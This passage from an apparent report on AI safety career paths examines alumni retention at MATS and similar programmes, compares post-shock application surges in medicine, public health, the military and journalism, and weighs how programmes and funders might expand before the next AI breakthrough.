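Some people who leave the field no longer want to do the work, while others want to but can't find a way. The available accounts contain far more of the second group. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had been applying for suitable safety jobs "for years now" and had found short-term grants too stressful. Another was a postdoctoral researcher working on other topics, and so had left AI safety work as defined here, but still thought about alignment in their spare time.

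The fellows on the winter 2023–24 extension had similar worries. Of the 16 who described their uncertainties, at least 60 per cent mentioned fierce competition for jobs or doubted that they had enough technical experience. Between 30 and 50 per cent mentioned visas or location, and a similar share mentioned money. At most 30 per cent questioned their own motivation, considered working on another cause, or wondered whether alignment was solvable. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a company, but outside safety.

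In May 2023, at the height of public interest, MATS called it a real concern that programmes might produce more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. When Kidd appeared on The Cognitive Revolution in early 2026, the host said AI safety was still hard to break into, even though many organisations were hiring.

Even people who are doing well may be able to stay only as long as their funding lasts. In a comment on Arb's assessment, one AI Safety Camp participant described leaving a job, spending four months on the camp project, and then going through MATS and about a year of independent research. They had eight and a half months of funding left. Programme organisers face the same pressure. Those running AI Safety Camp warned donors that their savings were running out and that they would "have to move on" if they couldn't raise enough.

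Burnout is harder to document. Nobody whose reply MATS published gave it as a reason for leaving, though one alum called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said friends from the programme made it bearable. MATS ran a workshop on preventing burnout for the winter 2023–24 cohort, so its staff evidently saw it as a risk.

Few alumni seem to move into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Only one of the 72 respondents in 2024 said they worked on it, and MATS heard from two more after it had closed the analysis. Clay estimated that about 4.5 per cent of the fellows in the LinkedIn dataset worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. MATS also knew of one alum who had joined a capabilities team and then transferred to safety work as soon as possible.

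A lack of jobs can also wear down a person's motivation. The respondent who had spent years applying was "starting to doubt" that their work would make much difference. That is a reasonable conclusion, since repeated rejection suggests that other people could do the job as well or better. Another alum felt out of place in the AI safety community after MATS, and became less interested and less involved. If either had left and given "lost interest" as the only reason, that answer would have been true but incomplete.

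### Does interest fade with the news?

Some expect people who enter AI safety after an AI breakthrough to lose interest as the news fades, because the news prompted it. Others expect them to stay, because anyone who gives up a career for a cause must have strong reasons that will outlast the news.

If interest fades with the news, people who entered AI safety in 2023 should have left sooner than those who entered before ChatGPT, and mostly because they lost interest. If conviction keeps people in the field, the 2023 entrants should have stayed at least as long, and those who left should mostly have done so because they ran out of money or couldn't find a job.

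The reasons people give fit the second expectation better. But people who lost interest in AI safety would also lose interest in surveys about it, so these sources would include few of them even if there were many. Comparing cohorts would be a fairer test.

The news hasn't faded either. There has hardly been a quiet six months in AI since ChatGPT came out, so anyone whose interest depended on headlines has had plenty. The high retention figures were all collected during a boom, when people would stay under both expectations.

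In the 2024 post about joining Google DeepMind's safety team, Irpan wrote that the move might not be permanent and promised to reconsider if there was an "AI winter", a long slump in AI progress and investment. This commitment depends on what AI can do rather than how much attention it gets, and it could end for a good reason if the danger came to seem remote. No AI winter has come, so Irpan's continued work in the field would not show what happens after one.

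Irpan also gave up less than most people who change careers. The move was within the same company, and Irpan expected to be fine financially if it went badly. The argument that sacrifice shows conviction therefore applies only weakly to Irpan, and probably to many others who move between teams at a large employer.

Making a sacrifice to enter AI safety doesn't always help people stay. Someone who resigns from a well-paid job may be more determined than a colleague who transfers internally, but has to live on savings or grants and will be forced out sooner if no job turns up. Sacrifice can also keep people in the field for reasons other than conviction. One MATS alum thought that staying in a machine-learning engineering job would have made them a better engineer. Going back to that kind of work gets harder after several years away, and a person may stay in AI safety partly for that reason.

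Most people admitted to selective programmes probably stay in AI safety for at least a year or two, and many of those who leave would have stayed if they had found work in the field. Interest may still have faded among the much larger number of people who were alarmed in 2023 and never got into a programme.

### How selection can hide the people who drift away

Much of the drop-off in interest probably happens before anyone is surveyed. A person who became worried in March 2023 and wasn't ready for that spring's MATS round had to wait until November for the next deadline. Those whose interest lasted only a few weeks never applied, so they don't appear in any alumni survey. Alumni surveys also leave out the many applicants who were rejected.

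The numbers in this table are invented. In this example, 1,000 people apply to a programme after a shock, and 800 of them became interested because of the shock. The programme has 60 places, and taking part doesn't change anyone's commitment.

| Invented example | Applicants | Still committed after two years | Admitted | Admitted and still committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested because of the shock | 800 | 120 (15%) | 24 | 20 (83%) |
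| Interested before the shock | 200 | 120 (60%) | 36 | 30 (83%) |
| All | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 60 | 50 (83%) |

The programme could truthfully report that 83 per cent of its alumni were still committed, although 85 per cent of the applicants prompted by the shock no longer were. Comparing alumni by what prompted them to apply would not reveal the problem, because those admitted stay at the same rate whether or not the shock prompted them. Someone would have to follow up the applicants the programme rejected.

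The example assumes that selectors are very good at recognising commitment. They admit about one in five of the people who will stay and about one in 76 of those who won't, which makes them roughly 16 times as likely to admit someone who will stay. Real selectors may do much worse. If they were only four times as likely to admit someone who would stay, about 56 per cent of those admitted would stay, still more than twice the rate for all applicants.

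Some evidence suggests that real programmes select in this way. MATS's entry requirements favour people who have been interested for a while. In its 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than what it adds. Kidd replied that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants and mainly aims to get them into the field faster. This selection makes MATS alumni a poor sample of the people a shock affects.

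An alumni survey can raise the figure again. Suppose that 30 of the 50 people in the example who stayed committed answer the survey, but only 2 of the 10 who didn't stay committed do. Retention among respondents would be 94 per cent.

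## Surges into other occupations after a public shock

AI safety has no complete record of who applied and who got in before and after a shock. US medical schools, public-health schools and the armed forces keep much better records, and each experienced an event that supposedly made people rush to join. Journalism has a similar legend about the Watergate scandal.

In *A Case for American STEM Education*, Dove disputes another well-known story, that the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 sent a generation of Americans into science. Dove calls it "mostly fiction" and describes science and engineering enrolment as virtually flat through the 1960s, but gives no yearly figures to support this.

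### Medical schools during COVID-19

The popular story in medicine was that people decided to become doctors after seeing Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, on television, or after seeing exhausted doctors care for COVID patients. This supposed influence was called the "Fauci effect".

The number of applicants to US medical schools rose 17.8 per cent, from 53,030 for 2020–21 to 62,443 for 2021–22, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *2025 Fall Applicant, Matriculant, and Enrollment Data Tables* (2025). In the previous two decades the number had usually changed by 2 or 3 per cent a year. Two years after the peak it was 52,577, about where it had been before the pandemic.

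The table separates people applying for the first time from those who had applied before (the total minus the first-timers).

| Academic year | First-time applicants | Repeat applicants | Students starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 38,580 | 14,450 | 22,239 |
| 2021–22 | 46,756 | 15,687 | 22,666 |
| 2022–23 | 38,721 | 16,468 | 22,710 |
| 2023–24 | 37,725 | 14,852 | 22,980 |
| 2024–25 | 38,599 | 13,347 | 23,156 |
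| 2025–26 | 41,830 | 12,869 | 23,440 |

In the peak year, medical schools had 9,413 more applicants than the year before, but only 427 more students started. Intake had been growing by about 1.5 per cent a year, which would have added about 330 students, so the surge added roughly 100. AAMC's *Medical school applicants and enrollments hit record highs* (2021) explains that schools can't expand quickly because they need more space, equipment, teachers and hospitals to train in. The surge may have affected who got in, though. The number of new Black students rose by 21 per cent that year, and schools accepted 5.9 per cent more women and slightly fewer men.

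Admissions leaders whom AAMC interviewed didn't believe in the Fauci effect. Mike Woodson of Tulane University said nobody in the new class had described an "epiphany because of COVID", and that the students had always planned to apply. Others thought the pandemic had nudged people who were already undecided. It cancelled the internships and travel that many had planned for a gap year, so those people applied right away. Interviews moved online, which saved applicants the cost of travel, and more people qualified for help with fees.

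On this account, most of the surge came from people applying earlier than they otherwise would have, so the number of first-time applicants should then have fallen below normal. About 8,300 more people applied for the first time in 2021–22 than in an average year before the pandemic, but over the next three years combined, first-time applicants fell short of that average by fewer than 400. Either many of the undecided people would otherwise have stayed undecided, or newly interested people replaced those who had applied early.

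Woodson was also describing people who had been admitted. Medical school applicants need science courses and an entrance exam, so someone who first thought of medicine in spring 2020 was unlikely to be in that class, however strong the Fauci effect was. Looking for sudden converts in MATS has the same problem. A student new to university in 2020 might have applied to medical school for 2023 or 2024, but first-time applications in those years were ordinary. They rose by 8.4 per cent in 2025–26, but a rise five years after the event could have many causes.

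By 2022–23, first-time applications had returned to normal, but total applications were still about 2,400 above their pre-pandemic average. Nearly all of the difference came from repeat applicants, whom schools had turned down before. The total therefore overstates how long the pandemic kept attracting new applicants.

### Public-health schools

Public health had a larger surge and could admit more of the people it attracted. The Association of Schools and Programs of Public Health's *2020 Annual Report* (2021) records a 20 per cent rise in applications to master's programmes, to nearly 40,000. According to The Nation's Health, the rise reversed a decade-long trend, and applications in March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, were already 23 per cent higher than a year earlier. That left people very little time to choose a degree and apply, so some of the increase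 may have begun for other reasons.

In the best study of this surge, Jemar Bather and co-authors applied an interrupted time series to Master of Public Health (MPH) applications from 2015 to 2023. This method is a more formal version of the excess-over-trend test that also measures how the slope changes after the event. They found an immediate 38 per cent rise in application rates, according to ASPPH's *New Research Article Examines COVID-19's Impact on Interest in MPH Programs*. ASPPH's *An Immediate but Fleeting Interest in MPH Programs* adds that rates fell significantly before the pandemic ended, although applications from people without US citizenship stayed higher.

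One school's figures can differ greatly from the national trend. At Brown University, MPH applicants rose from 437 to 948 in one year and then fell to 889, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *MPH program applications have doubled since onset of COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). The same article reports a national rise of 20 to 30 per cent in 2021. Data from Brown alone would have overstated the national surge several times over. Estimates for AI safety call for similar caution because most of the usable figures come from MATS.

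Unlike the medical schools, public-health schools turned much of the interest into degrees. The number of people graduating with a master's in public health rose by about 19 per cent, from around 18,000 in 2020 to 21,500 in 2023, then fell to around 20,000 a year later, according to Think Global Health's *Public health backlash hurts master's program enrollment*. Online teaching probably helped. George Washington University's online MPH had over 50 per cent more students in 2020, its associate dean told Fortune. The rise in graduates means that many of the extra students finished, but we can't tell from it whether they were more likely to drop out than earlier students, or how long they stayed in public health.

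The number of epidemiologists employed in the United States rose from 7,500 in May 2020 to 11,460 in 2025, so there was demand for some public-health graduates. But federal cuts then removed many jobs, and Heather Krasna, who studies the public-health workforce at Columbia University, told Think Global Health that the class of 2025 had entered one of the worst job markets she had seen. MPH enrolment had already fallen by 15 per cent in 2024–25, before the cuts.

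### Military enlistment after 11 September 2001

Applications to join the US active-duty enlisted force rose by 3 per cent after the September 11 attacks, from about 370,000 in fiscal 2001 to nearly 381,000 in fiscal 2002, according to CNA's *Characteristics of Active Component Non-Prior Service Applicants*, part of an annual statistical report on the armed forces. Fiscal 2002 began in October 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks. Fox News described the aftermath as the biggest boost to US military recruitment since the Second World War, but the official counts do not support that description.

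The number who actually joined for the first time fell slightly. The Department of Defense reports about 183,000 in fiscal 2001 and 176,408 in fiscal 2003. CNA's *Characteristics of Active Component Accessions* gives 181,510 for fiscal 2002.

Congress sets the size of each military service, and recruiters work to a target based on that size, so the number of recruits could hardly have shown a surge after the September 11 attacks even if many more people had wanted to join. In the first fiscal year after the attacks, the Army took 79,585 recruits against a goal of 79,500, and the Navy took 46,150, five short of its goal. When The Washington Times (2011) asked the recruiting commands about the supposed surge, the Army replied that there had been "no actual enlistment impact".

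*Recruiting Picture Murky in Post-Sept. 11 World* (Garamone, 2002) contrasts recruiting after September 11 with December 1941, when so many men tried to enlist after Pearl Harbor that recruiting stations sent some home to wait for their draft notices. The armed forces grew from about 1.5 million people in early 1942 to more than 10 million by September 1945, whereas in 2001 the government planned to keep them at 1.4 million.

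Calls and website visits to all the military services jumped in 2001, but many of the callers were veterans, older people, or people who just wanted to say they were proud of the military. Todd Crofoot, an Army recruiter at the time, recalled in *Teens Born After 9/11 Reach Military Age, Recruiters Face New Challenges* (2019) that many of the most enthusiastic callers didn't meet the Army's standards. However, recruits' average aptitude test scores rose in the following years. Among Air Force recruits who finished basic training between 2002 and 2005, patriotism was one of the top three reasons given for enlisting, but it had dropped out of the top three by 2011.

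Most young people surveyed after the September 11 attacks said the attacks had made them more likely to consider military service, but their stated plans to serve barely changed. According to CNA, the share who said they would "definitely" or "probably" be serving in the next few years went from 19 per cent before the attacks to 21 per cent afterwards and back to 19 per cent in November. It then fell to 16 per cent in December, rose to 24 per cent in January during strikes in Afghanistan, and returned to 19 per cent in February. Only differences of 5 points or more were statistically significant. AI safety workers' own accounts of what moved them may likewise be an unreliable measure of a breakthrough's effect.

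A Pentagon official gave a more favourable account in DVIDS's *Recruiters Recall Patriotism of Post-9/11 America*, citing an 8 per cent increase in young men likely to enlist, which lasted until 2005. The two accounts may not differ much. CNA also found that men became more inclined to enlist, although women became less so. An 8 per cent rise from a base of about a fifth would be less than two percentage points.

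The strongest evidence that the September 11 attacks increased enlistment is the number of contracts signed, which can exceed the number of people who start training. Simon and Warner (2007), in *Managing the all-volunteer force in a time of war*, report that Army contracts peaked at 92,600 in 2002 and fell to 68,400 by 2005. They accept that the attacks may have contributed to the peak, but the United States also went into recession in 2001, and unemployment rose from 3.9 per cent in 2000 to 6 per cent in 2003. They estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the unemployment rate increases enlistment by well-qualified recruits by 4.2 per cent, so the whole rise would have brought in about a fifth more of them even without the attacks. The technology layoffs of winter 2022–23 could similarly have increased the number of people moving into AI safety.

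The later fall in contracts also had causes besides fading patriotism. The Army cut its recruiters from about 6,100 to 4,400, the economy recovered, and the Iraq war put people off enlisting. Simon and Warner estimate that, after its first year, the war reduced enlistment of well-qualified recruits by about 25 per cent a year.

Military records also offer some evidence on whether people stay. The number of soldiers who re-enlisted after their first term rose from 21,400 in 2000 to 27,800 in 2005, when many who had joined soon after the attacks would have been making that decision. The increase may reflect lasting commitment, but it may also reflect money, since the Army was paying a $15,000 bonus to soldiers who re-enlisted in Iraq or Afghanistan, and military pay had risen by about 13 per cent after inflation. The figures also combine people who joined because of the attacks with people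 who joined for college money.

### Journalism enrolment after Watergate

Journalism enrolment doubled between 1967 and 1972, in a boom that began at least five years before Watergate, according to research by Maxwell McCombs that Campbell (2010) quotes. The scandal began with a break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in June 1972 and made the *Washington Post* reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein famous. Many people believe that their example filled the journalism schools. A later study by Lee Becker and Joseph Graf found "no evidence" that Watergate had any effect on enrolment, as Media Myth Alert's *Assessing the propellant effect* (2012) recounts. Becker and Graf attributed some of the growth to the subject's practical nature and its link to specific job skills.

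These studies don't rule out that some people became reporters because of Woodward and Bernstein. But a field that doubles in five years grows by about 15 per cent a year, and at that rate it would have doubled again by 1977 without any scandal. Someone comparing enrolment in 1972 and 1977 would have seen what looked like an enormous Watergate effect.

This case most resembles AI safety. The AI safety workforce was doubling roughly every two years between 2022 and 2025, so a large rise would have followed any AI release in that period.

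### How one event leads one person to quit and not another

Counts like these can't explain why the same event leads one person to change occupations but not a colleague. A possible explanation comes from the unfolding model of why people quit their jobs, which Lee and Mitchell (1994) proposed in *An Alternative Approach*. In this model, a sudden event can lead people to leave even jobs they like, whereas older theories held that people become dissatisfied, look around and then leave. The event may set off a plan the person already had, which the model calls a script (Osiwalska, 2026).

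The original model had four paths to quitting. Later versions split the fourth in two:

| Path | Event | Dissatisfied with the job? | Looks at alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sets off an existing plan | no | no |
| 2 | clashes with the person's values, goals or plans | not necessarily | no |
| 3 | clashes with the person's values, goals or plans | compared with the alternatives | yes |
| 4a | none | yes | no |
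| 4b | none | yes | yes |

Path 1 should be the fastest, because the person has already decided what would prompt the switch. An engineer who decided in 2020 to leave for AI safety once a model could hold a conversation would only have had to notice that ChatGPT could. Bengio's account is closer to path 2 or 3, since he described a growing conflict between his work and his values. Irpan's boredom with robotics belongs on path 4b, even though ChatGPT came out while Irpan was considering a move.

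*An unfolding model of voluntary employee turnover* (Lee, Mitchell and colleagues, 1996) first tested the model on nurses who had recently quit, using interviews and a postal survey. The results generally supported the model, but several nurses didn't fit any of its paths. *The unfolding model of voluntary turnover* (Lee, Mitchell and colleagues, 1999) clarified the ambiguous parts and tested the revised version on accountants.

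Studies have found that 92 per cent of accountants who left their jobs fit one of the model's paths, as did 77 per cent of nurses, but only 12 per cent of IT workers in a study by Niederman and colleagues. *A necessary clarification of the unfolding model of voluntary turnover* attributes much of the confusion to the rules for sorting people, because a diagram in the 1999 paper doesn't match its written explanation. On a strict reading, no path allows someone to both follow an existing plan and compare alternatives, so an engineer who had long intended to move into AI safety but still compared three fellowships before resigning would not fit the model.

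Even the 92 per cent is weaker support for sudden switches than it sounds. It is the share of leavers who fit any of the paths, including the two with no event, so events did not necessarily cause 92 per cent of departures. It also leaves out people who went through the same event and stayed. The model describes how people leave a job rather than how they choose the next one, so Coxon, who left the AI industry, and Benton, who moved to another safety organisation, could have followed the same path.

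### What carries over to AI safety

The number of places is likely to matter at least as much in AI safety as it did in these occupations. A fellowship that depends on experienced mentors has limited places, like a medical school, so a shock will mostly make it more selective. An online course can expand, as the online MPH programmes did. Governments can also choose to create jobs, as the United States did on a vast scale in 1942 and Britain did on a far smaller scale when it set up its AI Safety Institute.

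AI safety, unlike medicine, requires no licence. Anyone can start campaigning against AI development next week, and a good programmer may be able to contribute to research without another degree, whereas a would-be doctor needs years of compulsory training. Sudden switches should therefore be easier than in medicine, at least outside the selective fellowships. Leaving should be easier too, because a software engineer who tries AI safety for a year can usually go back, whereas a recruit has signed a contract and a medical student may have large debts.

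AI safety's small size also makes percentages misleading. The 9,413 extra medical applicants amounted to less than a fifth of the previous year's total, but they outnumbered the AI safety workforce of 2025 by more than eight to one. A few hundred newcomers could transform AI safety, though they would hardly be noticed in medicine. They could also triple applications to a small programme without any wider change in the careers people want.

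It is least certain how the response to one shock compares with the response to a series of them. Applications to public-health schools fell while people were still dying of COVID, which suggests that a continuing danger stops attracting newcomers once people are used to it. Steady news about AI may also stop attracting them. But a new model can do things its predecessors couldn't, and people who ignored ChatGPT may respond to a rogue agent or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If people are getting used to AI news, each comparable shock should produce a smaller excess of first-time applicants than the last.

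## How programmes, funders and individuals can prepare for the next shock

People in AI safety disagree about whether training programmes should add places before the next shock brings more applicants. The answer depends partly on whether programmes can grow without losing quality, and partly on how much time newcomers will have to contribute.

### The case for expanding early

In a March 2026 essay, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, whose capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, argued that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. A commenter on the essay argued for starting immediately, because donors connected with Anthropic and wider public alarm about AI would soon make money plentiful. Good people and projects to spend it on would then be scarce, and because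 they take time to develop, they would need to exist before the money arrived.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that advanced language models caused some of the field's growth, but that the field would have grown much less if nobody had been recruiting and training newcomers. It cites Coefficient Giving's survey of what influenced people's careers. However, Coefficient Giving says the 2023 survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so it can't show how recruitment's influence compares with ChatGPT's. Coefficient Giving also found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and people may have thought of its grantees because it was the one asking.

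The survey is more useful for deciding what to build. Of 329 respondents, 82 named a university group among their four main influences and 6 named MATS, which was then very new. If AI releases mostly prompt career switches among people who already know about AI risk, as the personal accounts suggest, funding student groups between shocks may do as much to prepare for the next surge as funding extra fellowship places.

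### Mentors and the fear of dilution

Others would rather grow steadily. In May 2023, MATS responded to criticisms that programmes trying to build a mass movement were training more people than there were jobs for, that some recruits would end up making AI more powerful, and that naive or deferential newcomers would lower the field's standard of reasoning. MATS accepted all three as real concerns.

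On jobs, MATS said its alumni had already started three teams or organisations that could hire others. On the concern about adding capabilities researchers, it said its typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject who would probably have worked in AI anyway. It estimated that the benefit of one additional safety researcher would offset the harm of five to ten additional capabilities researchers. If that guess is right, five people from a cohort going into capabilities work would cancel out the benefit of at most one safety researcher. To discourage deference, MATS made fellows write a plan explaining what danger their project addressed and how the work would help.

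MATS also relied on barriers to entry. It paid much less than an industry internship, asked hard questions on its application form, and advertised mainly inside the AI safety community. Most of the 381 people who said how they had heard of the summer 2023 programme came from that community or from effective altruism. A public shock weakens this protection because it attracts people from outside those communities. MATS has since chosen to recruit more widely, saying in its call for winter 2027 applicants that it wanted people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", including technical researchers with no experience of machine learning.

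In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said he did not really understand the worry about dilution. He argued that if weak candidates arrive, programmes and funders can keep their standards high, forums can moderate more strictly, and funders can slow the field down as a last resort. A commenter objected that people who feel unfairly excluded will not just go away, and that some will learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, which makes every application less informative. The commenter thought this was already happening at MATS, saying that the typical fellow had got worse and that about half could not explain why AI might threaten human survival.

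Kidd disagreed, citing MATS's falling acceptance rate and rising coding scores and mentor ratings. But the commenter's theory also predicts a falling acceptance rate. The commenter suspected that ratings had risen because MATS had added mentors who cared mainly about machine-learning skill. Kidd thought that was basically correct and saw it as an advantage, so their disagreement is largely about what makes a good fellow. Ratings from mentors who have taken part since the early rounds would be a fairer test of whether quality has dropped, because the same people would be judging each round.

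Mentors may also be less scarce than they were. Kidd wrote that MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026, which means it turned down between two and three for each one it accepted. Some of the rejected applicants would presumably have been poor mentors, but others might be good enough for a reserve list that a programme could call on after a shock.

Part-time, remote programmes are a cheaper way to take in more people after a shock. SPAR took about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd attributed the difference to SPAR being remote and part-time and paying no stipends. Kidd would also bet that the average SPAR participant has much less research impact than the average MATS fellow. SPAR would therefore be a poor replacement for MATS, but it could be worthwhile for people who would otherwise not get a place on any programme.

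### An invented example of adding places

Suppose a programme has 100 places. Normally 1,000 people apply and 15 per cent of them are strong enough, so 50 of the 150 strong applicants miss out. A shock then doubles applications for two rounds, and the share who are strong enough falls to 10 per cent. In each of those rounds, 100 of the 200 strong applicants miss out. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that selectors always recognise a strong applicant and that nobody applies twice.

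| Plan | Strong applicants who miss out in each shock round | In each of the next two rounds | Total over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 places throughout | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| 200 places in the shock rounds, then 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 places in the shock rounds, then 200 | 100 | 0, with 50 places spare | 200 |
| 150 places throughout | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The last three plans each pay for 200 extra places over the four rounds. If the places are added immediately, all 200 go to strong applicants, but if they are added after two rounds, only 100 do, because the surge is over by then. The other 100 could go to people who missed out earlier, if they were still interested. The COVID surge in medical and public-health applications had largely passed within about two years, so a programme that needs a year or more to expand might well do so too late.

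A programme that already rejects 50 good applicants a round can fill 50 more places in any round. For such a programme, permanent growth works as well as a perfectly timed surge and doesn't require predicting the next shock. Surge capacity is more useful to a programme that can normally admit everyone it wants.

Real selectors make mistakes, and those mistakes do more harm to a cohort during a surge. Suppose an assessment passes 80 per cent of strong applicants and 5 per cent of the rest, and the programme fills its 100 places at random from those who pass. In a normal round, about 74 of the 100 would be strong, but in a shock round only 64 would be. So the critics are right that a surge can dilute a cohort even when a programme keeps the same standard. To maintain quality, the programme has to make its assessment stricter, or spend more time on each applicant when it has twice as many.

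Extra fellows also need mentors. MATS had about 100 mentors for its 126 offers in summer 2026, so at the same ratio 50 more fellows would need about 40 more mentors. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, each fellow should expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. For 50 fellows over a ten-week programme, that is at least 500 hours, not counting time spent reading drafts. A programme could agree in advance with mentors and a funder to add a set number of places if the number of strong applications passes a certain level. The trigger should not be total applications, which can double without much change in the number of people worth admitting.

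### Sending newcomers to other kinds of work

A third view is that the field should stop treating research as the default. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay listed policy researchers, operations staff, managers, recruiters and communications people among those the field now needs. The grantmaker thought many of the people whom larger safety organisations were hiring would achieve more by starting or helping to build organisations that recruit and train others. Kidd likewise argued that the field gives researchers more status and pay than founders, and so loses people who could create new places. Both have an interest in this conclusion, since Kidd runs a training programme that the grantmaker's team funds.

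The commenter who criticised MATS's selection also thought inexperienced founders would do harm. The commenter argued that the best organisations have leaders who worked out their own understanding of the problem, usually by writing about it, and that young founders without such an understanding will drift towards whatever sells, such as building training environments for the big AI companies. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that had built such environments, compared with about 150 organisations promoting AI safety. The commenter answered that this business had become very profitable only recently, and offered to bet that many more would follow. Neither distinguished founders with years in the field from recent arrivals, the people a shock would bring.

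Governments and universities can also create places for people who want to move into AI safety. After the warnings of 2023, some people already in the field argued that they should do a little less of their own research and help officials, journalists and academics who had just become interested. These newcomers had money and authority that the field lacked, and their early choices, such as what a new laboratory studies first, would be hard to change later. The people arguing for this admitted that the interest might not last and that working closely with new allies could make AI risk a partisan issue. Several governments did stay interested and set up their own AI bodies.

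There are now some entry routes for this kind of work. MATS introduced a track for founders and fieldbuilders in autumn 2026. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* gives people three months to work on projects other than traditional research. The previous summer's projects included some from Britain's AI Security Institute. But policy and operations are easier to enter mainly for people who already have relevant experience, such as civil servants or charity managers.

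### How much time a newcomer has

Forecasts of AI progress affect both how fast to expand and how long to train. MATS argued in 2023 that rapid growth is harder to justify if advanced AI is a long way off, because there is time for fewer people to work more carefully. If it is close, getting many researchers working in parallel matters more. For one person, a rough calculation is:

useful months = months left − months spent retraining

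"Months left" means the time until AI can do the work itself, or until it is too late for the work to help.

The shorter forecasts leave very little time to prepare. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported a longer forecast from the researcher Ege Erdil. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

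The table compares a 6-month and a 24-month route for someone who starts retraining at the beginning of December 2026.

| Time runs out at | Months left | Useful months after 6 months' training | Useful months after 24 months' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| the end of 2027 | 13 | 7 | none; training ends 11 months too late |
| the end of 2028 | 25 | 19 | 1 |
| the start of 2040 | 157 | 151 | 133 |

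If the time for useful AI safety work runs out at the end of 2027, a two-year master's degree won't help, however good it is. If it runs out in 2040, the degree is better than a shorter route as long as it makes the person about 14 per cent more productive each month, which two years of training could easily do.

Someone who thinks the two dates equally likely can expect an average of 79 useful months from the 6-month route and 66.5 from the 24-month route. If every month counts equally, the longer training has to make the person about 19 per cent more productive to match the shorter one, which seems to favour longer training even for someone who takes the short forecast seriously. If a month of work just before the danger arrives is worth ten times as much as a month in the longer scenario, the required gain rises to about 66 per cent, and the shorter route looks much better.

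The calculation is crude in other ways. Erdil's date of 2040 is a median, which implies about even odds that full automation comes sooner. AI could also take over research well before it can do everything else. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay guessed that perhaps half of the people who began seriously studying AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI as researchers. Another commenter replied that most of the field's influence comes from helping people understand the situation, and the first commenter agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications. The grantmaker added that many people, including some university students, had gone from getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year.

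Forecasts also change faster than people can retrain. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward again in November, mainly because of one report on progress at Anthropic. A person halfway through a two-year course could see the case for it disappear or come back. A plan that produces something useful every few months is safer than one that produces results only at the end.

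### What was open in late 2026

AI safety had far more places for career changers in 2026 than when ChatGPT came out. The table, mostly from cleverhack, shows when some of the main programmes stopped taking applications.

| Route | Application deadline | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 3 May | about five months of research, with a stipend |
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | 6 September | 12 weeks from 19 January, $6,400 a month |
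| ERA fellowship | 13 September | 10 weeks in Cambridge, with a stipend |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 20 September | 13 weeks in London, £15,000 |
| MATS Residency | 31 October | 6 to 24 months, $155,000 to $285,000 a year |
| BlueDot courses on AGI strategy and AI governance | 8 and 15 November | introductory and policy courses |
| Anthropic Residency | 22 November | six weeks to six months, for established technical leaders |
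| GovAI summer fellowship | 22 November | governance research or applied projects |
| AI Safety Camp | 29 November | team projects |

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, two days after MATS closed its winter round. Anyone who decided that day to change career had five days left to apply to ERA and twelve to apply to LASR Labs. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November, applicants had two days left for GovAI and Anthropic, and MATS, ERA and LASR Labs had all closed. For people who decide to switch at times like these, cleverhack's main advice is to fill in expression-of-interest forms, which nearly every programme keeps open between rounds. The forms would also help programmes measure shocks, since their dates don't depend on when a round opens.

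In 2026 MATS began moving to three cohorts a year, so newcomers wait less and the programme can react more often. Even so, someone who applied at the September deadline would finish in April, seven months later. OpenAI (2026) closed applications for its pilot fellowship in May and planned to end it in February, about nine months later. Under the shortest forecasts, waiting for a place could cancel out much of the time a newcomer would save by joining a programme.

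The most generous new offer, the MATS Residency, is for people who already have a research record. Its "Bridge" track is for academics and industry researchers from neighbouring fields, but the Residency takes at most 30 people a year across its three tracks. The next window opens in March 2027.

BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* can pay people much sooner. BlueDot sets up a grant within a few days of approving it and expects a weekly update, a review every three months and a short report at the end. Only its course participants, alumni, facilitators and active community members are likely to be eligible. Newcomers would need to take a course or get involved first, so the grants are better suited to people who were already interested before the shock. Funders who want to reach others could pay for short trial periods, or promise a temporary income to people who try AI safety and then can't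 find another job. The promise would cost little if most people could easily return to their old line of work.

### Quitting at once or testing fit first

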